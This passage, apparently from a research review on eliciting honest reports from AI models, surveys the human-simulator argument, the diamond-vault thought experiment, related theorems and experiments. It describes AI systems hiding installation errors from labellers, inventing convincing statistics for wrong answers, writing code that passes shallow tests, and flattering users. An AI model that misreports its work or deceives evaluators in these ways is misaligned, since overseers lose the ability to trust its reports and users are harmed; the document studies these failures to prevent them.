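Low accuracy makes good calibration easier still. Wu and colleagues report that their small model, trained only on mathematics, had a calibration error on SimpleQA comparable to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it was much less accurate. This is encouraging evidence that sensible confidence estimates carry over to new subjects, but a model that can answer few of the questions can also get a low calibration error by giving a low probability each time. OpenAI similarly observes that a small model with no Māori can easily recognise that it can't answer a question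 in the language, while a model with some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

#### What the outcome really measures

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its probability of whatever the grader records. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. A model that answers "the United States" might be 99% sure that this is true, but only 80% sure that it matches the reference, which could say "USA". The model then gets the best expected score by stating 80%. The difference will be small for most questions, but the stated probability is still a prediction of how the answer will be graded.

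The difference is larger for the hotel program if the tests never include a stay over New Year. A model that knows this scores best by stating a low probability of a fault, no matter how sure it is that the code will fail. The scoring rule has worked correctly, but the report is still dishonest if the user takes it to be about the program rather than the tests.

### Questions whose answers never arrive

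Some questions may never have an outcome to score, such as why a negotiation failed or whether an unbuilt design would have been safe. Developers have to hope that a model trained to report honestly on scorable questions will also do so on these.

Tests on new subjects give this hope some support. RLCR models trained on HotpotQA were better calibrated on mathematics and trivia than models trained on correctness alone. When Fan and colleagues trained models on code and tested them on mathematics, their method had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR. But the benefit shrinks as the test data become less like the training data. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often still high in absolute terms.

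In all these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the new questions, because they needed them to measure calibration. They tested whether calibration carried over to new subjects, but not whether it carried over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. A model that had learned to predict the grader's result would do as well on every test as one that reported its own beliefs, yet its answer could still differ from its belief on a question that no grader will ever settle.

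Some checks on a model's stated probabilities don't require knowing the correct answer. If only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled different answers to the same question and added up the confidence the model gave each one. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On new datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-trained model's totals did. Developers could run the same check on questions with no known answer. A total of 150% would prove that the confidences can't all be sound probabilities. Even if the total were 100%, the confidences could still represent either the model's own beliefs or its predictions of what humans would conclude.

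## Why a model may learn to simulate its labellers

A proper scoring rule rewards honest answers to questions that somebody will eventually settle. Friedl and colleagues point out that eliciting latent knowledge also requires the model to answer honestly when nobody will ever score it. Paul Christiano argued in several essays in 2021, and then in a longer report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, that training on human labels may instead produce a model that works out what a person would conclude.

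### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and machinery that only the AI can operate well enough to stop a sophisticated thief. The owner can watch through a camera. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated one.

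Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. A plan gets a good rating if it keeps the diamond on its pedestal, but also if it ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and nothing steers the search away from these last two outcomes.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that, partly because a clever enough plan might fool every camera. They also think the owner would be in a dangerous situation if he had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system.

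The predictor should contain the missing information, because it can forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft only if its calculations reflect the tampering. The researchers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The simplest way to train the reporter is on cases that people can judge. The developers let a weaker AI operate the vault, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious. People label these cases, and the developers hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

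### Two reporters with the same answers

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets, sets of variables joined by arrows that show how they depend on one another. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

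A direct translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond, checks which of the person's categories they belong to, and answers accordingly. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

| What happens | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
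|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked picture over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless fake video and takes the diamond | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only in clear cases like the last one, where the model understands the question but gives an answer that is unambiguously wrong and that it knows is wrong. The best sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

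Real networks probably don't work as neatly as a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a training method meant to work for every network has to work for one that does, and that they don't expect messier networks to be easier to make honest. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims a method is guaranteed to work, but it isn't evidence about how ordinary training usually turns out.

### The argument and its critics

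The argument has five premises:

1. Where the labels are right, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
2. Where the labels are wrong in a way the model can predict, the human simulator scores better.
3. Nothing in the loss favours the direct translator.
4. The human simulator may be simpler to learn.
5. In use, the model will face questions that people get wrong.

If all five are true, a model could pass every test its developers set and still report to the owner that his diamond is safe after a thief has taken it.

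#### Whether there is one honest answer

Premise 1 works best for closed questions. A reader of Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) objected that most questions have many honest answers. Someone who asks how to design a chair wants the useful truths, and choosing those requires knowing what people value. To choose well, a model might need to predict people anyway.

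Hubinger replied that developers could train on narrow questions, where both kinds of model give the same answer, and rely on generalisation for open ones. This would work only if they could first establish that the model had learned to answer honestly, which he described as the hard part. An honest model will often need to predict people, as the objection shows, but it can use these predictions to decide which facts to mention without using them to decide what the facts are.

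#### Training only on confident labels

Developers can't reliably avoid premise 2 by discarding every label that people weren't sure of, because people can be confidently wrong. The skimmer has no doubts about the hotel program, and he will make the same mistake with similar programs.

A model that honestly gives "no fault" a 20% probability has a loss of 1.61 each time the skimmer writes "no fault" about a program like this, while a model that predicts his verdict with 95% confidence has a loss of 0.05. Even if the skimmer's mistakes are rare, the total gap grows with each one, so in a large enough dataset it will outweigh any fixed tendency of the network towards honest answers.

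Mistakes that the model can't recognise don't cause this problem. If a chair is hidden behind a curtain and neither the labeller nor the model has any sign of it, both kinds of reporter will leave it out. Developers therefore only need labels free of errors that the model could detect and predict. This is easier to achieve than perfect labels, but it only returns them to the situation in premise 1, where the two reporters score equally.

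#### The hope that honesty generalises naturally

When two reporters have the same loss, training could still favour the honest one. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible at first sight. The predictor has already inferred what is happening in the vault, so putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer a question.

This is a real possibility, but it depends on how neural networks tend to learn, which the loss doesn't determine. Tests on real models can show what they tend to learn in particular cases. Developers could also add cases where the loss does favour honesty, for example by taking labels from the person who planned the tampering, but the reporter might then learn to simulate that better-informed person.

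#### Whether a simulator is simpler

If training tends to find the simplest function that fits the data, premise 4 could determine which reporter the developers get. Hubinger compares two models with the same picture of the world and the same conclusions from it. They differ only in how they turn those conclusions into an answer.

The honest model translates the question into its internal terms, looks up the answer and translates it back. This requires rules that connect its internal terms to all of natural language. The model that simulates its labellers searches its conclusions for one of the form "the person answers A to question Q", then outputs A. It can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it, so its last step should be much simpler than the honest model's translation.

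However, Hubinger thinks this advantage may well disappear. A picture of the world that includes people must also include a lot about how they use language, and the honest model could reuse that information. He describes two cases where it couldn't easily do so. The model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make it hard to work out what a word means. Or it might represent human reasoning together with all its mistakes, so that reusing the information about language would mean copying the mistakes too.

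A different objection, from *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, is that if every label is correct, "just figure out the answer" seems a simpler aim than "predict what people think". Predicting adds a step, because a model that predicts human answers still has to work those answers out.

That essay also explains that a human simulator need not be trying to look good to people, though it is commonly misread that way. The reporter may have learned to work out answers itself, much as a person would, because this was easier than learning to read the predictor's unfamiliar internal variables. It then gets hard questions wrong because it never uses the predictor's knowledge, which would answer them. On this view, developers need to give the reporter the right structure more than the right goal.

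The correction is useful because it removes any need to assume a deceptive motive, but the owner of the diamond still gets the same wrong answer. The point about the extra step is less convincing for language models. Pretraining has already taught them to predict what people write, so predicting the human answer may take little extra computation.

Christiano also described in 2021 how an AI with no other reason to model people could learn to simulate them. Suppose an AI classifies plants in its own way and has no category that matches "tree". To answer a question about trees, it has to convert its categories into human ones, and the rules for this could be long. A shorter method might be to generate the video it would expect given its own understanding of the garden, then work out what a person would believe about the garden after watching it. This method gives correct answers until someone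 tampers with the camera.

#### Whether anyone has to ask such questions

Developers could avoid premise 5 by never relying on plans that people can't evaluate. Christiano and colleagues found that people who were optimistic about alignment usually hoped for something similar. They expected either that honest answers would be easy to get, or that weaker systems, working in steps people could check, would help find a solution before anyone needed to trust a stronger one.

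The reply is that systems which choose plans by their predicted results may be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build them. A milder form of the premise already holds, since people ask models to check programs for faults they can't find themselves.

### What Friedl and colleagues prove

The 2021 argument is informal, but Friedl and colleagues turned two parts of it into theorems. In their example, the evaluator is the engineer who labels code, though it could equally be a machine. The model says whether a snippet is correct, the evaluator forms its own best guess, and the model earns one point if the two match and zero if they don't.

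An evaluator that can directly observe whether the code is correct always gives the right verdict, but one that can only read the code may be wrong. A model that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator". This term generalises "human simulator" to include labellers that aren't human.

#### When the labels contain predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 concerns what Friedl and colleagues call learnable mistakes. An evaluator makes one when, given everything the model observes,

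the most likely value of E ≠ the most likely value of Y.

For example, the model believes the hotel program has a fault but is 95% sure that the skimmer will write "no fault". Its expected score is 0.95 for answering "no fault" and 0.05 for answering "fault".

The theorem, mentioned earlier, is that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent (one that performs optimally under all the conditions considered) is dishonest. The proof takes three steps:

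1. The score depends only on matching E, so the best-scoring answer is the most likely value of E.
2. A robustly capable agent always gives the best-scoring answer.
3. Such an agent also has an accurate picture of its environment, so it believes the most likely value of Y, which in these cases is a different answer.

The result is narrower than it may sound, because Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all its answers are honest. A model that predicted the engineer only on the kinds of code he gets wrong, and reported its own belief about everything else, would still count as dishonest. The theorem also assumes perfect performance. A real model that hasn't learned how the engineer goes wrong may keep giving its own best guess, even though this lowers its score.

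#### When every training label is right

Theorem 5.2 instead assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, such as when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. It states that a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof compares scoring the model on whether it gives the answer most likely to be true with scoring it on whether it matches the evaluator. On the training data, the same answers are best under both. An agent that matches the evaluator perfectly in every situation therefore gets the highest possible score in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. That agent repeats the engineer's mistake when it encounters the subtle fault.

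Friedl and colleagues call a method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore shows only that developers who can't rule out the simulator can't be certain of avoiding it. The probability of getting the simulator could be one in a million or nearly one. By the same reasoning, such a method may also produce an honest agent.

The paper's abstract gives a broader version of the result, that no feedback-based training that "depends only on agent behaviour" can guarantee honesty. But a method that uses only behaviour can still fail to be indifferent, because learning algorithms have tendencies of their own. If developers could show that an algorithm always produced the honest agent, the theorem would not apply to it.

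Both theorems also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator has an accurate picture of the world and errs only because it can't observe everything. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator assumption is too optimistic. Their results leave out the mismatch of concepts that makes translation hard in the vault, so they support premises 1 to 3 but provide no evidence on whether simulation is simpler.

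### Penalties for human simulators

If a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers in training, developers can try to tell them apart by how they work, adding a penalty to the loss for some feature they expect only the simulator to have. Christiano and colleagues test such ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The breaker can win with any possible situation, however unlikely, so a method that loses the game might still work in most situations.

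#### Size and computation

One proposal is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If developers train a separate reporter for each kind of question, each translator needs only a few definitions.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a billion parameters. The human simulator needs those billion parameters whichever predictor it uses. To count the people in a room, a translator might need a million parameters if the predictor represents solid objects, but ten billion if the predictor represents the fields that make up their atoms. In the second case, the penalty would favour the simulator.

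Developers could instead penalise computation. A simulator has to work through a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. This advantage might grow with the predictor, since the translator would have more to reuse.

But looking up an answer takes computation too. In a predictor with ten trillion variables, it could mean consulting a great many of them. If the training questions need only easy inferences about what a person would think, simulation could still take less computation. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because some, such as one that depends on breaking a code, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less damaging than the one about complexity, because a cleverly designed set of questions might give the translator a large enough advantage.

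#### Where the reporter looks

The predictor calculates the predicted video last. A human simulator depends on that video, while a translator can use earlier results. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has calculated that the thief took it. A simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether a person would see the rip. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late results.

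The counterexample involves a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if he is sure that nobody can detect the theft. At that point the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to answer early therefore does best to say that it is safe.

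Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator works with only one particular predictor, so it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged that predictor's internal variables, while a simulator that reads only the video would be unaffected. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it wasn't. The check would take little space if the predictor was simple to describe, as a huge simulation with a few physical laws would be.

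Developers could also compare answers across cases. If two break-ins are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it shows on camera, the reporter may be simulating a person. A more elaborate simulator could avoid detection by giving answers that would look consistent to a person. It is unclear whether this would take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it might not, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

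After several rounds of the game, the researchers were no longer sure that they faced a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical problems with particular methods. Christiano put the chance of a method that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Making honest translation pay for itself

Christiano had earlier proposed a three-step method that tries to remove the simulator's advantage in simplicity. It uses the rules for honest translation to make something else in the model simpler to specify.

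The model has two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the human answer. The learning process first specifies both outputs and the parts of the world that don't involve people. It then fills in the model of people, requiring the two outputs to agree on a set of reliably labelled questions. Most possible models of people would fail this requirement, because the people in them would use words wrongly. Ruling those out reduces the information needed to specify the right model of people.

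Suppose we measure complexity in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify something. The world without people takes 1,000,000 bits, the model of people 50,000, the rules for honest translation 5,000, and the instruction to look up the human answer 500. If the agreement condition saves 5,000 bits on the model of people, the totals are:

| Model | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers only | 1,000,000 + 50,000 + 5,000 | 1,055,000 |
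| Predicted human answers only | 1,000,000 + 50,000 + 500 | 1,050,500 |
| Both outputs, with the agreement condition | 1,000,000 + 5,000 + 500 + 45,000 | 1,050,500 |

The honest rules now save as much complexity as they add, but this only makes an honest model as simple as one that predicts the labeller. To favour the honest model, Christiano next adds questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong and a more careful process gets right. A model that predicts the ordinary labeller will fail on these. The final step is to keep errors out of the data by asking people to compare two answers and recording a judgment only when they are confident that one is better.

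Hubinger concentrated on the first step and found several other models that would meet its conditions with fewer bits. The most serious problem with the original version was that a model can impose any condition on the training data using only the bits needed to state that condition. One such condition is that the two outputs agree, but a rival model could instead require that part of each input be predictable from the rest. This might determine most of the model's picture of the world, including how people use language, so adding the agreement condition would save few further bits. The honest rules would then take more bits to specify than they saved.

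Hubinger tried to repair this by requiring agreement on every possible input, not just those in the dataset. But people will give wrong answers to questions they don't understand, and the two outputs shouldn't agree on those, so he exempted questions that the modelled person couldn't understand.

The exemption allows a model to represent people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". Every question is then exempt, so the condition is always met and no longer saves the bits that were supposed to offset those required for honest translation. Hubinger considered this essentially fatal to the repaired version. One possible solution would be to require agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone could define these without referring to what people understand.

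The model could also save bits by leaving out events that are complicated to specify. For example, specifying what a person would say after living for a million years is complicated, so the model might represent people who would never choose to live that long. Its predictions would still fit the training data, where nobody has done so. Hubinger found a revised procedure that doubled the number of bits this shortcut requires, but he acknowledged that it might not be enough and that part of the procedure was probably impossible to carry out in a neural network.

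These objections refute particular versions of the proposal. They also depend on training behaving like a search for the shortest description, which is only approximately true of real networks.

### Proposals from the prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, invited others to join the game. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win if it survived all the counterexamples published so far, and the organisers then described new ones.

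#### Answers that help another model

The largest group of winning proposals rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI. For example, a second model might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal activity. A direct translator should help with this, because its answers reveal what the predictor has worked out. A human simulator would help less, because it would give the same answers whether the diamond was safe or a thief had hidden the theft perfectly.

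An answer can carry information unrelated to its meaning. For example, a reporter could choose between "the diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" according to a code that the second model had learned. Developers can block this by allowing only short, fixed answers. They can also check that the answers are consistent with one another, so that the reporter can't freely invent details.

Even then, the reporter could hide a code in claims that nobody can check, such as the Alignment Research Center's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could drop questions as plainly irrelevant as that one, but wherever tampering is possible, there will be relevant facts that the video doesn't settle. The reporter could even use its answer about whether tampering had occurred as part of the code. The organisers still awarded prizes to proposals vulnerable only to this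 counterexample, because they thought it took a substantial extra assumption to suppose that such a code would be easy enough to compute.

Rewarding a model for answers that are useful to a person works less well. If the person's task is to predict the rest of the video, a human simulator may help more than an honest reporter, because it describes a world where everything works as the person expects and that matches what the camera will show.

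#### Small changes in the world

Another winning proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might put up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second in the next theft, then in a quarter, and so on until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would say each time that the diamond had gone, while a human simulator would switch abruptly to saying it was still there once the screen went up too fast for a person to see.

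To apply the penalty, developers need to know when two situations are similar. They could look for situations in which the predictor's internal activity is nearly the same, but those situations aren't always similar. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that can reverse a sentence's meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, so it would be penalised too.

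#### Staying honest from the start

The last family of proposals closely matches a hope that the Alignment Research Center says is common among machine-learning researchers. Developers would start with a simple predictor, for which direct translation might be the easiest way to answer questions. They would then gradually make the predictor more capable and update the reporter at each stage, penalising large changes. If each step is small enough, adjusting an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator.

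This can fail if the predictor develops a new way of representing the world instead of refining the old one. At first, the predictor might give the new representation so little weight that its predictions hardly changed. But the reporter would already need a whole new set of rules to translate that representation, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler. The reporter might then answer honestly about thefts that the predictor represents in the old way, and simulate a person when the predictor uses the new one.

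## Experiments in which labellers know less than the model

In theory, training could produce human simulators. To find out what it produces in practice, researchers have trained models on the judgments of simulated labellers who have only a partial view, on rewards that simulate the judgments of people in a hurry, and on the answers of smaller models that make many mistakes.

### What a reward model learns from a partial view

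The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two outcomes' scores into the odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other. It works well when labellers see everything that matters, because a reward model fitted to enough of their choices then recovers how much better one outcome is than another.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the labeller sees only part of what an AI system did. She has to guess the rest, so she compares what she expects each outcome to be worth:

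V(A) = sum over possible events of P(events | what she saw of A) × value of those events;

probability that she prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(V(A) − V(B))).

The probabilities in the first line are her own, and β measures how consistently she picks the outcome she thinks is better. A reward model fitted to her choices learns V, so reinforcement learning favours whatever looks best to her. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, because it fits the same choices.

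A labeller who reasons perfectly well may still misjudge a system. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would value its behaviour correctly on average, even without watching it. Real labellers don't know how often a system hides its failures, and the system can exploit a wrong guess.

#### A worked example

An assistant installs software on a user's computer. It has installed some drivers, which are worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. Success gains the user another 10 points and failure loses 5. The labeller sees only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed installation does not appear in the log, but a hidden failure loses the user 1 point more than a visible one.

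Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried the installation (worth 1 point in total) and that it hid a failure (worth −5). She therefore values such a log at −2, while she values a log with a visible failure at −4.

| What the assistant does next | Real average value | Average value to the labeller |
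|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The user would be best served if the system attempted the task and showed any errors, but training favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system scores better by making the labeller overestimate its performance. In this example, training would favour hiding errors unless the labeller was more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors concealed a failure.

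A suspicious labeller causes a different problem. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But she values the silent log this leaves at −4.4, while trying to install CUDA with errors shown averages −2.5. Training therefore favours attempting the CUDA installation, even though it will probably fail, because the log then shows her that the assistant is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

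If one policy looks best but a different policy is really best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

#### Correcting for what the labeller believed

If developers knew what the labeller would believe on seeing each log, they could estimate the value of what happened rather than what appeared to happen. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated labeller in four settings where ordinary training had found an inferior policy. Correcting for the labeller's beliefs produced the best policy in three.

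It failed in the first case above, where installation succeeds half the time. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed errors, so the labeller's choices reveal only the average value she places on success with and without suppression. A learner could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a low value to success without suppression, and still match every choice she made. The researchers attributed one of their three successes to luck, because the same ambiguity was present in that case.

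Where there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her values. Getting her beliefs even roughly right is still difficult, because people infer different things from the same log and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about.

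The labeller's beliefs about the system itself matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe route worth 0 points and a risky one that gains 10 points if the system makes the right next move and loses 10 if it doesn't. A labeller who thinks the system will make the right move 80% of the time values the risky route at 6 points and prefers it. If the system makes the right move only 40% of the time, the risky route is worth −2.

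Dandekar and colleagues primed people to change their beliefs about a system's abilities, and the participants' preferences shifted significantly. In simulations, training usually worked best when the labeller's beliefs about the system's abilities were close to what it could achieve after training. It often did worse when the labeller assumed the system would play perfectly. A labeller can therefore understand the task completely and still give misleading preferences because she misjudges the system she is training.

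### Hurried people and convincing answers

The software example is a toy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training has a similar effect on real people. They used two tasks with known right answers:

- Reading: the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
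- Programming: the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading tasks and 10 students who could program. They paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

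For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from the preferences of users of a public chatbot site. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote two or three simple tests. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

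| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. With the first reward model, evaluators of the reading task became less accurate than chance.

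The trained models argued more convincingly for wrong answers. On the reading task, the original model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model invented statistics that readers believed and kept its argument consistent. On the programming task, the trained model's code had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading it, and the faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

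Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than before (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't stopped trying. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors, depending on the training, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded models for real correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

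The experiment is weaker evidence about honesty. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and a model that has misread a passage may argue for the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. To look for hidden knowledge, Wen and colleagues used a probe that had scored 99.3% at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. It may have missed what the model knew, or the model may not have known that its programs were faulty.

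The time limits also matter, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Evaluators with an hour would presumably have caught more errors. The study shows that training can exploit people who are in a hurry, as many labellers are.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is an everyday form of this problem, in which a model changes its answer to match an opinion the user has expressed. Preference training can encourage this if labellers like to be agreed with, and several earlier studies found that post-trained models are more sycophantic than the pretrained models they came from.

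In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics to establish what they call the model's true belief. They then repeated each question with an invented biography, in which the user might claim a PhD in mathematics and state an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, though a model may switch for reasons other than flattery.

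But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about a mathematics question. A model that gave its first answer a probability of 55% could reasonably switch to the mathematician's answer, and the new answer would then be honest. The switch alone doesn't show whether the model has deferred to his expertise or is only agreeing with him. To tell, researchers need to find out whether the network still represents its original answer as true.

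#### Models that err when they see a name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this on models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. For addition problems, the error was to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Asked whether 23 + 45 = 78, the model should answer "false" when the prompt names Alice and "true" when it names Bob.

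They made 96 such models from eight pretrained ones and 12 sets of questions. They then trained probes on the models' internal activity, using only easy questions with Alice's name, and tested the probes on hard questions with Bob's name. This imitates the position of a developer who can check simple answers given in good faith and wants to know the truth about difficult answers that may be wrong.

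A probe trained on Bob's answers ranked true statements above false ones only 53% of the time on his hard questions, while a probe trained on correct answers did so 87% of the time on Alice's. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions closed 75% of that gap when applied to Bob's hard ones. When the training questions weren't limited to easy ones, the best probe closed 89%. So the networks usually still represented the right answer when they gave Bob's. Probes on the middle layers worked better than probes on the last layers, where the activity is closer to the final output.

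On hard questions, the best probe closed 92% of the gap on one set but only 40% on a set of science questions. Two methods for finding a truth signal without labelled answers did much worse, closing 15% and 36% when Mallen and colleagues applied them directly to the mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions.

The researchers also tried a method that only flags suspicious answers. They recorded the model's normal internal activity on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. The method ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's 95% of the time, without any examples of wrong answers to learn from. A developer could use it to decide which answers to check by hand.

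Correct answers may be easier to find in these models' internals than in those of a model trained only on the skimmer's labels. Half of their fine-tuning required correct answers, which rewarded the network for continuing to compute them. The name also marked exactly when the network should err. A model trained only on the skimmer's labels has no such marker, and its training never requires a correct answer on a program he would misjudge.

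#### How post-training changes the picture

Ying and colleagues found that flattery is much harder to detect. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in five areas: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained in one area generally worked in the others. But in the post-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, the probes did barely better than guessing when the model had switched to a user's answer.

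The researchers then compared post-trained models with the pretrained models they were built from. In two Llama models, probes trained on the areas other than ethics scored 74% on flattery before post-training. Afterwards they scored 62% in the larger model and 59% in the smaller one. Qwen models showed a similar change. Post-training seems to have made the models represent flattery less like other kinds of falsehood, which Ying and colleagues suggest may help explain why chat models flatter more.

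Another possible explanation is that some of these models really had adopted the expert's answer, in which case a probe for falsehood should detect nothing. A single probe trained on all the areas together, including flattery, worked well on every one, which is partial evidence against this explanation. Something in the network therefore does distinguish the answers that changed, but it might show only that the user talked the model out of its first answer, not that the new answer is false.

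Researchers may also be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues altered a smaller Llama model's activity along the direction shared by all kinds of truth, its preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly. Altering activity along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth raised that preference slightly. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief must be something the model relies on. By that standard, the result counts against treating the shared direction as the model's belief.

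### Small teachers and large students

People are expensive to hire, and researchers can only study their mistakes on questions where someone else has the answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small model. Working at OpenAI, they used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new questions. This is the teacher.
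2. Fine-tune a large model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a measure of what the large model can do.

They then calculated how far the student got from the teacher's level towards the ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

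In a separate image-recognition test, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student reached 64.2%, recovering 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between teacher and ceiling, or about 42%. That share would be 0% if the student copied its teacher perfectly and could reach 100% if it ignored all the teacher's mistakes.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
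|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student; often above 50% with better teachers |
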